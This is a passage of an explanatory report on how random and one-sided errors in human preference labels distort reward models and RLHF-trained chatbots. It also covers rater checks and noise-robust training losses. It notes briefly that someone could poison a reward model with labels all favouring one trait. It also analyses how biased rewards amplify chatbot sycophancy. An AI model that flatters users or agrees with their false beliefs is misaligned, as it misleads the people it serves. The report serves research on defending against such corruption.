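The numbers in both examples are illustrative, and the hypothesis is untested. Most of the evidence that annotation work causes psychological strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot replies. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have planned a pilot study, but it would compare the language of three versions of a public model and would not study raters. At best, it would show that their measures can detect an unusually comforting style, which could have many other causes.

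A vendor could test the idea more directly by randomly assigning raters to distressing or neutral material, then giving both groups the same pairs of replies. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose similar controlled studies, with ethical review because the material could harm the raters.

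## How corrupted labels change a reward model

Some bad labels will get past even the most careful checks on raters, and the reward model will learn from them. The harm depends partly on how many there are, but more on whether they consistently favour one kind of reply. If they do, they can reverse what the model learns, and collecting more labels the same way doesn't help. Random clicks mostly shrink the differences between the model's scores, which extra labels can largely make up for.

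### What random clicks do to the scores

Suppose that a share p of sincere raters would choose reply A over reply B, and that a share c of all the labels are random clicks. The random clicks split about evenly, so the survey formula for a contaminated percentage applies, with q, the share of bad answers that go to A, equal to one half. A's share of all the labels is therefore

(1 - c)p + c/2

If 80% of sincere raters prefer A and 20% of the labels are random, A's share is 74%.

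A still wins unless every label is random. Subtracting one half from the formula gives (1 - c)(p - 1/2), which is positive whenever p is more than one half and c is less than 1. Random clicks reduce A's lead but can reverse it only by chance in a small sample.

The size of the lead still matters, because a reward model turns it into a difference between two scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference that best fits a set of labels is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's share to B's share. For the sincere labels, that is ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39. Including the random clicks lowers it to ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05.

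Most experimenters flip labels instead of randomising them, so readers have to convert their figures to find the equivalent share of random clicks. Only half of all random clicks contradict the sincere answer, so an experiment that flips 30% of the labels imitates a dataset in which 60% of the labels are random clicks.

| Random clicks | Flip rate | A's share, if 80% of sincere raters prefer A | Difference in scores | Labels needed |
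|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 1 × |
| 20% | 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 1.6 × |
| 40% | 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 2.8 × |
| 60% | 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 6.3 × |
| 80% | 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 25 × |
| 90% | 45% | 53% | 0.12 | 100 × |

The last column estimates how many more labels a developer would need to be as sure that A is better as they would be without random clicks. Random clicks multiply A's lead by 1 - c, and the number of labels needed to detect a lead is proportional to the inverse square of its size. Going from no random clicks to 20% raises the number of labels needed by about 60%, while going from 80% to 90% quadruples it.

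Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a related result for chatbots trained directly on preference pairs. When preferred and rejected examples are easy to tell apart, the trained model makes almost no mistakes until the flip rate gets close to 50%. The gap between that point and 50% shrinks roughly as √(log N / N), where N is the number of labels, so going from 1,000 labels to 100,000 would cut it by a factor of nearly eight. When the examples are harder to tell apart, the model needs far more labels to cope with the same flip rate. The proof covers a simplified model early in training, but when Im and Li trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the way performance declined also depended on the data.

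Random clicks shrink large score differences by a greater proportion than small ones. With 20% random clicks, if 60% of sincere raters would choose reply A over reply B, the score difference falls by about a fifth, from 0.41 to 0.32. If 99% would choose A, it falls by more than half, from 4.60 to 2.11. The reward model still scores a terrible reply below a good one, but by much less than it should.

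### Experiments with random errors

In an early test, reported in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly flipped 30% of the training labels in four public preference datasets. They trained reward models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, and measured accuracy as the share of held-out pairs in which a model scored the originally preferred reply higher. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, while the probabilities they gave to the preferred reply moved towards 0.5, as the formula predicts.

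Keeping 79% of the best accuracy can mean doing little better than chance, because random guessing is right half the time. If the best accuracy was 70%, guessing would achieve 71% of it. A model that kept 79% would be right on about 55% of pairs, and one that kept 95% would be right on about 67%. The 79% figure came from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The chat version of the same model kept 93%, but Meta had already trained it on some of those labels.

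Shen and colleagues suggest that better datasets can tolerate more wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues later found evidence for the opposite. They flipped labels in three datasets, trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on each, and tested the models on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons.

| Training data | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 83.9% | 69.4% | 60.6% |
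| UltraFeedback | 71.8% | 70.2% | 66.5% |
| Anthropic | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |

Before the labels were corrupted, the model trained on Skywork's strictly selected pairs scored 17 points higher on RewardBench than the model trained on Anthropic's data, but afterwards it scored nearly four points lower. The Skywork model probably lost more because it had learned more from its good labels. The RewardBench scores also understate the Anthropic model's decline, because the benchmark's comparisons differ in kind from those in the training data. On held-out pairs from Anthropic's own data, that model's accuracy fell from 68.1% to 60.0%.

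In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced labels with random ones, so their percentages are contamination rates and need no conversion. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on a dataset in which raters had marked on a seven-step scale how much better one reply was than the other. Accuracy on RewardBench was 84% with the original labels, 80% with a quarter of them random, 76% with half, 72% with three-quarters and 53% with all of them random.

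With half the labels random, accuracy fell much more on reasoning questions (from 80% to 62%) than on safety questions (from 90% to 88%). Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that safety preferences are less affected by corruption because they are clearer. But accuracy on reasoning questions was higher, at 72%, when three-quarters of the labels were random, so some of these differences are probably chance.

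They also tested what they call systematic shift, which moves a label one step up or down the scale with equal probability. The model did just as well when every label was shifted. But the shift never reverses a preference, since "slightly better" can become "better" or "about equal" but not "slightly worse". The test therefore simulates raters who misjudge the strength of their opinions, and has little bearing on raters who favour a particular kind of reply.

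### Why accuracy can hide the damage

Accuracy measures only whether the model gives the better reply the higher score. If sincere labels would produce a score difference of 1.39 and corrupted labels shrink it to 0.12, the model still ranks the pair correctly, and a developer who looks only at accuracy will see no change.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured both accuracy and score differences in two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion), trained on 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's data. Flipping about 16% of the labels halved the average score difference for DeBERTa, and flipping about 33% halved it for Gemma. Yet DeBERTa's accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% of the labels flipped, and flipping the first 10% lowered it by only 0.9 percentage points.

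The 0.9-point drop in accuracy hides nearly all of the changes in individual verdicts. The model trained with 10% of the labels flipped disagreed with the model trained on the original labels on about 11% of test pairs. Given the net drop, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some verdicts would probably change between any two training runs, even without flipped labels.

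The corrupted models also depended more on superficial features. The correlation between a reply's score and its length was weak in the original model, at 0.16, but rose to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were flipped. The flips did not favour long replies, so random errors in the labels had biased the scores towards length. A plausible explanation is that length is easier to learn from weak evidence than the subtler signs of a good answer.

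The test labels can be wrong too. If a tenth of them are flipped at random, a model that is right 90% of the time will appear to be right 82% of the time, and one that is right 80% of the time will appear to be right 74% of the time, so the gap between them shrinks from ten points to eight. Errors that consistently lean one way are worse, because a model that has learned the bias will score higher on test labels from the same raters.

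A reward model's accuracy, even when measured correctly, only loosely predicts the quality of the chatbot trained with it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found a weak positive correlation between the two, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different chatbots. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three other studies in which a more accurate reward model did not necessarily produce a stronger chatbot.

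A better test is to train several models and compare them statistically. Wu could detect even 10% corruption this way, but the test required either the extra models or a reference known to be clean, and developers rarely have both the reason and the means to run it. Wu also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, one of the datasets in the table above. Correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

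Raters may not notice when a reply they rejected is presented as their choice. Wu had 50 people on Prolific choose between chatbot replies. On 200 occasions, Wu then showed them the reply they had rejected, told them they had chosen it and asked them to explain why. They objected to only 9% of the swaps in their explanations, though some said afterwards that they had noticed.

### What random errors do to the trained chatbot

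Gao and colleagues trained a chatbot directly on preference pairs, without a reward model, so they could measure the finished chatbot. They used a small language model (770 million parameters) and two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering requests for help. A larger model supplied the correct labels, and the researchers corrupted a chosen share of them. The larger model also judged how often the trained chatbot's answers beat those of the model it started from.

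When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the chatbot's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, each additional 10 points lowered it by 20 to 30 points. With 45% of the labels flipped, the chatbot was still better than before training. Workers would produce that error rate if they clicked at random nine times out of ten and correctly otherwise. With 50% flipped, training made the chatbot worse.

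This pattern fits the last column of the table of random clicks. Gao and colleagues kept the number of pairs fixed, while the number they needed grew slowly at first and then steeply. A developer with fewer labels would presumably reach the steep part sooner.

Zhang and colleagues found similarly small losses at a moderate flip rate. A chatbot trained directly on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs with their original labels had a win rate of 86.0% against reference answers, counting a tie as half a win. When 20% of the labels were flipped, the win rate was 83.5%. On the harmlessness pairs, the same flip rate lowered it from 71.0% to 69.5%.

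Evidence from simulated control tasks, where the trained model moves a body instead of writing text, is less reassuring. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, report that some existing methods lost up to 73% of their performance on particular datasets with no more than 20% of the labels wrong. That is the worst case, from a paper proposing a rival method, and control tasks differ from conversation in many ways, but it shows that a modest share of wrong labels can do harm.

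A developer may also miss the damage during training. Wu had a language model write 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and used corrupted reward models to pick the best. As a reward model got more replies to choose from, it always gave its pick a higher score, even if half of its training labels were wrong. The uncorrupted reward model scored the picks of that half-wrong model no higher than replies chosen at random.

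Neither Shen and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues tested errors that consistently favour one kind of reply, such as long or flattering ones. Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of error. In one, every label was equally likely to flip, and in the other two, the flips fell mostly on close comparisons. They found little difference between the three and concluded that the rate of errors matters more than the type, but that conclusion doesn't extend to raters who consistently favour one kind of reply.

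### When the bad labels lean one way

Suppose that the raters behind the bad labels save time by choosing the longer reply, and that they do so with probability q. Let p now be the share of sincere raters who would choose the longer reply. Its share of all the labels is

(1 - c)p + cq

The same formula follows from a more general equation that Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use for feedback with a different error rate in each direction. If μ is the chance that a sincere vote for the longer reply turns into a vote against it, and ν is the chance of the opposite error, then

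observed share = (1 - μ - ν)p + ν

Random clicking makes the error rates μ and ν both equal to c/2, which gives the formula for the random case. Raters who favour the longer reply make μ equal to c(1 - q) and ν equal to cq, which gives the formula for the directional case.

Suppose most sincere raters prefer the shorter reply, so p is less than one half. The reward model will learn the opposite once the longer reply gets more than half of the labels:

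(1 - c)p + cq > 0.5

Rearranging gives

c > (0.5 - p)/(q - p)

If the bad raters always choose the longer reply, q is 1. For a close comparison, where 45% of sincere raters favour the longer reply, the threshold is then 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. For a clearer comparison, where 25% favour it, the threshold is 0.25/0.75, or about 33%. If the bad raters choose the longer reply only three-quarters of the time, the thresholds rise to about 17% and 50%. If they click at random, q is one half and both thresholds are 100%.

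Random clicks in 20% of labels leave every majority intact. But if 20% of labels come from people who always choose the longer reply, the majority flips in every comparison where between 37.5% and 50% of sincere raters prefer the longer reply. Close comparisons like these are common in preference data, because developers often ask raters to choose between two replies from the same model.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that raters' errors can be independent and still survive averaging if they are biased in the same direction. Bad raters therefore do not have to coordinate, or even make their errors at the same time, to affect the reward model. Someone could also exploit this to corrupt a model deliberately, by supplying labels that all favour the same thing.

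Researchers cannot tell from the labels alone whether this has happened. If 56% of the labels favour the longer reply, perhaps 56% of people sincerely prefer it. The figure would also be 56% if a fifth of the labels came from people who always choose the longer reply and only 45% of the rest favoured it. Pan and colleagues accept that the error rates generally cannot be worked out from the corrupted feedback, so their method needs a small set of clean labels.

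Identifying each rater doesn't solve the problem either. *BA-DPO* (2026) presents a method for estimating how strongly each rater favours a feature such as length. The paper proves that raters' votes can show how biased they are relative to each other, but not how much of their shared bias is a genuine preference. The developer has to decide that separately and must also name the feature in advance. Any shared bias the developer doesn't name stays in the trained model.

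### Errors concentrated on a few prompts

A contamination rate is an average, and the rate in a reward model's training data may vary widely by subject. Suppose 5% of a dataset's labels are bad, and all of them fall on a fifth of the prompts, perhaps because one small team labels every chemistry question. Then 25% of the labels on those prompts are bad (0.05/0.20), and none of the labels on the other prompts are.

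If the bad labels all favour the longer reply, a rate of 5% spread evenly would reverse only the comparisons in which more than about 47% of sincere raters chose that reply. If the bad labels are concentrated in the affected fifth of the prompts, that threshold drops to 33% there, so a reply that two out of three careful chemists would reject would nearly win.

This would barely change the overall accuracy score. If the bad labels reversed the model's ranking of one in ten of the affected pairs, accuracy across the whole dataset would fall by at most two percentage points.

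Error rates also vary with the difficulty of the comparison, since raters disagree more about replies of similar quality. In a paper that came before *CleanRM*, Pan and colleagues show how this affects training. For each example, the expected penalty is the average of the penalties for contradicting the right label and the wrong one, weighted by the chance of getting each label. If more than half of the labels for one kind of example are wrong, the wrong answer gets more weight there, however clean the rest of the dataset is.

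To find out which pairs matter most, Wu flipped every label on either the closest 30% of pairs or the clearest 30%. Flipping the closest pairs nearly destroyed what the reward models learned. DeBERTa then disagreed with the original model on 40% of test pairs, close to the 44% after flipping half of all labels at random. After flipping the clearest pairs, it disagreed on only 23%.

This is surprising, because a reward model adjusts its scores most after an unlikely label, so a wrong label on a clear pair should do more harm. The result needs repeating, preferably on models larger than the two that Wu used. Zhang and colleagues provide some support for it. They trained a reward model only on pairs that gave erratic results during training, and people also found the responses in many of these pairs hard to tell apart. The chatbot trained with this reward model lost to reference answers 47%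 of the time, compared with 25% for a chatbot whose reward model was trained on the whole dataset. That experiment isn't the same test, however, because it left out the clear pairs and did not flip any labels.

Gao and colleagues had also concentrated their errors on close pairs, but found them no worse than evenly spread errors. The difference in flip rates can reconcile the two results. In the version where Gao and colleagues made flips more likely on closer pairs, the chance of a flip never exceeded one half, so the correct label remained the more likely one for every pair. Wu flipped all the labels in the chosen group, which left no correct labels there to offset the errors.

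More realistic tests are starting to appear. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) made label flips more likely on pairs with similar scores, with average flip rates of 20% and 40%, and separately checked its correction method on a 14-billion-parameter model. But all of these researchers corrupted a public dataset by rule. Real raters may stop paying attention on long conversations, late in a shift or in subjects they don't understand, and a rule that mainly flips close pairs captures only some of this.

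### How training amplifies an error

A wrong score does harm only when the developer uses it to train or choose something. Training then reinforces whatever responses the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this can turn a slight bias among raters into a common model behaviour.

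If training works ideally, the chance of each reply is its chance under the starting model multiplied by exp(βr), rescaled so that the chances add up to one. Here r is the reply's score, and β measures how hard the developer optimises. A larger β means a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model.

With only two kinds of reply, flattering and candid, this becomes

new odds of flattery = old odds × exp(β × score advantage of flattery)

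Suppose the starting model flatters people 20% of the time (odds of 0.25), and 45% of sincere raters prefer the flattering reply. With clean labels, the reward model scores the flattering reply 0.20 lower than the other reply. If 20% of the labels are random, the gap shrinks to 0.16. If that 20% instead comes from raters who always choose flattery, the flattering reply gets 56% of the labels (0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2) and scores 0.24 higher than the other reply.

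| How hard the developer optimises (β) | Flattery with clean labels | Flattery with 20% random clicks | Flattery with 20% of labels always favouring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| 5 | 8% | 10% | 46% |
| 10 | 3% | 5% | 74% |

Within each column, every row uses the same labels, so the reward model is equally wrong in each row. When the errors come from random clicks, training harder still improves the chatbot, but more slowly. When the errors are directional, training harder makes the chatbot worse, so a developer who responds to disappointing results by training for longer will speed up the decline.

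Random errors can also cause problems here, although the table doesn't show it. They shrink the score differences, so a developer may optimise harder to get the same improvement. If the reward model has also come to depend more on length, as Wu found, harder optimisation will increase the effect of that bias.

For simplicity, the table gives every flattering reply the same score. Real scores vary, and Shapira and colleagues show that the average can then be misleading. Strong optimisation gives great weight to the highest-scoring replies, so a few very highly rated flattering replies can make flattery more common even if candid replies score better on average. A check that compares only average scores would miss this.

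The effect also depends on the starting model, because training can only make a reply more common if the model sometimes produces it already. If the model flattered people 0.1% of the time, the scores in the last column would raise that to about 1% at a β of 10. If it were equally likely to flatter or be candid, the same scores would raise its rate of flattery by many more percentage points.

A developer can produce a similar effect without changing the chatbot, by having it write several replies and showing the user the one with the highest score. In the extreme case, where the reward model scores every flattering reply above every candid one, the user sees flattery whenever at least one of the replies is flattering. If each reply has a 20% chance of being flattering, the user sees flattery 59% of the time with four replies and 97% of the time with 16.

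Shapira and colleagues then tested the theory by biasing preference data in several ways, across a range of models and datasets. Reward models often gave higher scores to replies that agreed with a user's false belief, and this changed the trained model's behaviour in every set-up they tried. This is the closest of the experiments described here to a test of directional contamination, though the researchers designed the biases themselves.

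Changing a reward model's scores gives further evidence that the bias passes through it to the chatbot. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a way to edit a 7-billion-parameter reward model to weaken its biases. Two smaller chatbots trained with the edited model were less wordy and less sycophantic than those trained with the original, and no worse in quality. Using the edited model only to choose among finished replies had the same effect. The experiment doesn't show where the biases came from. Careless raters are only one possibility, since honest people also like long and agreeable answers.

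## Which survey checks and designs work for AI feedback

If bad labels lean one way, training harder on them makes the chatbot worse, so developers have good reason to keep them out of the data. Survey researchers use many methods to try to screen out bad responses, but few have been tested on preference labels. Known-answer pairs and records of each rater's work over many tasks look the most useful, and shuffling the order of the replies takes almost no effort. None of the usual checks reliably catches a rater who has a good chatbot choose for them.

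| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Whom it may wrongly reject | Tested on feedback data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap questions | People who skip instructions | Attentive impostors, chatbots | People who read the replies but skim the instructions | Yes, in one small experiment |
| Known-answer pairs | Random clicking, some fixed habits | Chatbots, carelessness on harder pairs | Good raters, if the pairs are few or debatable | Yes, in one small experiment |
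| Shuffled order | Nobody, but it stops a habit of choosing one side from favouring one kind of reply | Habits such as choosing the longer reply | Nobody | Partly |
| Same pair in both orders | Random clicking, always choosing one side | Consistent habits, consistent chatbots | Honest people with no settled preference | Partly |
| Written reasons | Gibberish, copied text, some chatbot use | Good chatbot explanations | People with a polished style | As training data, but not as a check |
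| Device and location checks | Linked accounts, rented servers | Residential proxies, careless people at home | People who share a connection or use a VPN | No known test |
| Identity and credential checks | Some duplicate accounts and false qualifications | Rented accounts, carelessness | Careful people who won't share documents | No known test |
| Vetted lists | People with a bad record | Good raters who later stop trying | Newcomers | No known test |
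| Monitoring across tasks | Repeated carelessness, heavy cheats | Habits that most raters share | People with unusual tastes | Partly |

### Trap questions against known-answer pairs

A trap question in rating work usually tells the rater which reply to choose, while a known-answer pair looks like any other comparison. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, researchers asked 90 people on Prolific to choose the safer reply in nine pairs, two of which were checks. Half saw the checks as ordinary pairs. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them that this was an attention check and which reply to choose.

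The other seven pairs measured the quality of each rater's work. Among raters who saw the hidden known-answer pairs, those who got both right chose the expected reply on 92.2% of the other pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who missed at least one. Among raters who saw trap questions, in the form of added instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap between raters who passed and those who failed was therefore 11 percentage points for known-answer pairs and seven for trap questions.

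The difference is plausible, but the experiment was too small to establish it. If ten people failed in each half, they judged only 70 other pairs between them, and the margin of error on their accuracy would be about nine points. The task description also warned everyone that a bonus depended on a check that looked like the other questions, which probably made people more careful than usual.

The traps could also fail careful raters. In one, the instruction was to choose a reply that recommended posting hurtful comments about an ex-partner. A rater who compared the replies carefully but missed the instruction would have chosen the safer reply and lost the bonus.

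To find pairs with a clear answer, the researchers picked the two on which a reward model was most confident. On most of six public datasets, when such a model's most confident tenth of pairs was checked, its choices matched the existing labels more than 90% of the time. Some answers are still doubtful, so the researchers suggest having experts review the list of pairs. Experts could also correct for the reward model's biases. If the model scores long replies too highly, it will be most confident on pairs where it scores the longer reply higher, and a rater who always chooses the longer reply will pass the check.

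### How many known-answer pairs are enough

If a rater is right on each known-answer pair with probability a, the chance of getting at least m of n pairs right is

P(pass) = sum, for k from m to n, of C(n, k) × a^k × (1 - a)^(n - k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of n. A random clicker is right half the time, so they pass all five pairs with probability 0.5^5, or about 3%. A careful rater who is right 90% of the time passes all five with probability 0.9^5, or only 59%.

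| Rater | 5 right out of 5 | At least 14 out of 20 | At least 80 out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random (right 50% of the time) | 3% | 6% | Almost 0% |
| Clicks at random on half the pairs (right 70%) | 17% | 61% | 2% |
| Careful (right 90%) | 59% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 raters click at random and the other 900 are careful. Requiring five correct answers out of five check questions passes about three clickers but rejects 369 careful raters, about two-fifths of them. Requiring 14 out of 20 passes about six clickers and rejects only two careful raters. Clickers make up about 0.6% of those who pass under either rule, so requiring a perfect score loses many careful raters and barely changes the share of clickers.

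Twenty pairs are still too few to catch a rater who pays attention half the time. The golden-questions paper recommends using between a few tens and a hundred pairs, partly because raters can learn to recognise a small set. A developer can spread the pairs over several weeks of work, but it has to pay for labels it doesn't need.

The choice of pairs matters as much as the number. A rater who always chooses the longer reply will pass every time if that reply is better in 14 of the 20 pairs, but will score ten and fail if it is better in only ten. A developer can balance the pairs in this way for any habit it anticipates. Chatbots will judge most easy pairs correctly, but pairs that current chatbots tend to get wrong could expose some raters who rely on them.

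### Shuffling and repeating pairs

Suppose raters never err when the better reply is on the left but err 40% of the time when it is on the right. If the platform shuffles the replies, the better one appears on each side half the time, so the error rate is 0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 40% = 20%, whichever reply is better. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this weighted average in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* to turn unequal error rates into equal ones.

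In their model, each side has a fixed error rate, whatever the replies contain. They mention a rater who favours GPT-4's replies regardless of quality, but shuffling can't correct that preference, because the rater will favour GPT-4's reply on either side. The platform also has to shuffle the replies before the rater sees them. If GPT-4's reply was always on the left, rearranging the dataset afterwards won't show whether the rater preferred GPT-4 or the left side.

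*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia in which raters supplied by Scale AI preferred the second reply in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%. The raters may have favoured whichever reply they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second replies. Putting the replies in random order would have made the second explanation unlikely.

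Showing a rater the same pair twice can reveal carelessness even when there is no right answer. Liu and colleagues compared this approach with having an expert inspect the labels. If 60% of careful people prefer reply A, two careful people will agree only 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the time, while a careful person and a random clicker will agree 50% of the time. For three public datasets with many close comparisons, they calculated that even an ideal inspector would need to check 100 to 500 labels per rater, so inspection might save little compared with paying experts to do the rating.

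An honest rater should agree with themselves more often than with an expert. If c is the share of a rater's labels that are random clicks, and δ measures how much the rater's honest preferences waver, then in Liu and colleagues' model

P(same choice twice) = 1/2 + (1 - c)(1 - δ)/2

If δ is 2%, an attentive rater repeats 99% of choices, a rater who clicks at random on a fifth of pairs repeats 89%, and one who always clicks at random repeats 50%. The formula assumes that a rater who reads the first copy of a pair also reads the second. If attention lapses independently each time, the 89% falls to 81%, which makes the careless rater easier to spot.

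The method depends on δ being small, and Liu and colleagues assumed values for it instead of measuring it. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of human and AI evaluators in several languages, provides some support for a small δ. It repeated a random 10% of comparisons with the options reversed, and people gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average. By the formula, c would be below 20% even if carelessness caused all of the inconsistency.

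Reversing the options also catches people who always click on one side, since they contradict themselves every time. It might catch some chatbots too. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), twelve AI judges kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons on average when the order changed. Four AI judges in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) chose the same position both times in 24% to 53% of pairs. But the AI evaluator in *PARIKSHA* was about as consistent as the people, so passing this check is weak evidence that a person made the choice.

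### Asking for reasons

Asking raters to explain their choices might make them think harder, and it gives reviewers something to inspect. Wang and colleagues collected a written reason with each preference and tested whether the reasons also improved a reward model. A language model trained to write a comparison and then name the better reply scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while one trained only to name the better reply scored 90.0. Their best conventional reward model, which also used the strength of each preference and separate helpfulness ratings, scored 94.1.

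The reasons therefore did not help as training data, at least in this form. The experiment doesn't show whether writing them made the raters more careful, because every rater had to write them. Testing that would require asking a random half of the raters for reasons and comparing the two halves' accuracy on known-answer pairs.

Written answers are helpful but fallible evidence of chatbot use. In the survey by Xu and Malkin, two people read the responses and judged how likely it was that AI had written them. They accepted 11 respondents whom the copying, pasting and self-report rules had flagged, and suspected six whom those rules had not flagged. Few respondents seemed to be disguising the chatbot's style, which helped the readers but may not last.

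### Devices, identities and track records

Location data can reveal groups of linked accounts. In Xu and Malkin's basic survey, 40.8% of Mechanical Turk respondents had closely related IP addresses, while no Prolific respondents did. Some of those workers could simply have shared a household or an internet provider. Residential proxies, which some AI training workers already use, can make linked accounts look unrelated.

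Other behavioural signals can be less useful than their accuracy suggests. Xu and Malkin found that counting how often people left the survey page identified suspected chatbot users with 79.9% accuracy. But about 77% of respondents were not suspects, so labelling nobody a suspect would have been nearly as accurate. In rating work, using this signal could penalise the best raters, who leave the page to check a fact or run code.

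Identity checks show who owns an account, but not who is doing the work or how carefully. People already rent out verified AI training accounts, and Pew's attempt to match respondents to voter records made its data worse. A chemistry degree is evidence that a rater could judge a chemistry answer, which matters a great deal on expert projects, but it doesn't show that they read the answer. Identity checks may be most useful after another check has caught someone, because they make it harder for that person to return under a new name.

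A good past record is more informative if someone has checked the work. The Mechanical Turk workers in Xu and Malkin's survey all had approval rates above 98%, yet most triggered the rule for suspected chatbot use. CloudResearch's approved workers passed more attention checks than ordinary Mechanical Turk workers, but on surveys, not on comparisons of chatbot replies. An AI developer could make its own list of approved workers by testing applicants on pairs of replies where the better one is already known. It would need to keep testing them afterwards, since workers could try hard only during the trial.

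Continued monitoring suits cases where a few people cause much of the damage, as with the AI-assisted submissions on Prolific. The Dawid-Skene method can help identify unreliable raters, unless many of them share the same bias.

Wang and colleagues used a simpler filter on each pair. They collected three to five ratings, kept the three closest together, and discarded the pair if those three were still far apart or averaged to no preference. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect. Much of that increase was automatic, because keeping the most similar ratings is bound to raise agreement. The filter removes careless outliers, but it also removes the rating of a thoughtful rater who noticed an error everyone else missed.

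### Paying people to be careful

Companies can also use checks to set pay. Liu and colleagues modelled a company that announces a payment rule and a rater who then decides how carefully to work. The company sees only the results of n checks, such as how many repeated pairs got the same answer twice. The researchers compared a bonus for reaching a pass mark with pay that rises steadily with the share of checks passed.

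Suppose there are 100 repeated pairs and δ is 2%. Under steady pay of $1 per consistent pair, an attentive rater earns about $99, and a rater who clicks at random on a fifth of the pairs earns about $89. If the company instead pays a $50 bonus for at least 85 consistent pairs, the less careful rater still gets the whole bonus more than 90% of the time, so paying attention to that last fifth of the pairs earns almost nothing extra.

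The company could raise the pass mark, but raters would adjust to the new one. With more checks, a rater can predict the outcome better and aim closer to the mark. Liu and colleagues measure the result as a shortfall, meaning how much worse off the company is than if it could see effort directly. For large n, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to

- 1/√(n log n) with a bonus, and
- 1/n with steady pay.

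Going from 25 to 100 checks would therefore cut the shortfall to about 42% of its earlier size with a bonus and to 25% with steady pay. No payment rule can improve on the 1/n rate of steady pay. More informative checks also reduce the shortfall, and they reduce it more with steady pay.

The proof assumes that raters dislike uncertain pay, that they find each extra bit of attention at least as burdensome as the last, and that the company knows enough about them to predict their response. It also assumes they can choose any level of attention. If they could choose only between a few fixed levels, such as working properly and not working at all, a bonus would work extremely well, because a modest number of checks would be enough to distinguish those levels.

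The model's assumption most likely to fail is that raters who stop paying attention click at random. A real rater paid for consistency could always choose the longer reply, or give both copies of a pair to a chatbot, and earn the full amount. Also paying for correct answers on pairs with known answers would make always choosing the longer reply less profitable. The Prolific experiment did not test whether bonuses improve work, because everyone in it could earn one, so the case for paying for consistency still rests on mathematics and simulations.

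### Training that expects some wrong labels

A developer can also change the training to allow for errors. Let L(A over B) be the usual training penalty after a label of A. If the developer thinks that a share e of labels point the wrong way, it can use

(1 - e)L(A over B) + eL(B over A)

After a label of A, training then moves the model toward a probability of 1 - e instead of 1, as Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*. With e at 10%, the blended penalty is lowest when A's score is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, higher than B's, which limits how confident the model can become. The usual penalty has no such limit, so if a pair's only label is wrong, a large model can keep pushing the scores apart in the wrong direction.

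Random flips suit this method because they don't change which reply is ahead. If a share s of the labels favour A, the blended penalty makes the model learn a probability of (1 - 2e)s + e, which is above one half whenever s is. It does shrink A's lead, however, and random flips have already shrunk it once. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, show that the blended penalty is biased for this reason. They subtract the second term instead of adding it, and rescale:

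[(1 - e)L(A over B) - eL(B over A)]/(1 - 2e)

The model now learns (s - e)/(1 - 2e), which exactly undoes random flips at rate e. The table below shows both versions applied to two cases from earlier sections, with e set to 10%. In the first, 80% of sincere raters prefer reply A, and 20% of all labels are random clicks. In the second, 45% of sincere raters prefer the longer reply, and 20% of all labels come from people who always choose it.

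| | Reply A, with random clicks | Longer reply, with directional errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sincere raters who prefer it | 80% | 45% |
| Share of all labels, which ordinary training learns | 74% | 56% |
| Blended penalty | 69.2% | 54.8% |
| Corrected penalty | 80% | 57.5% |

The corrected penalty recovers the sincere preference when the errors are random clicks. When the errors are directional, neither version of the penalty restores the shorter reply's lead, and the corrected one makes the mistake worse. It widens the lead of whichever reply is ahead, because e measures how many labels are wrong but not which reply they favour. To get back to 45%, the developer would have to know that a fifth of the labels automatically went to the longer reply, subtract them, and divide by the remainder, which gives (56 - 20)/80.

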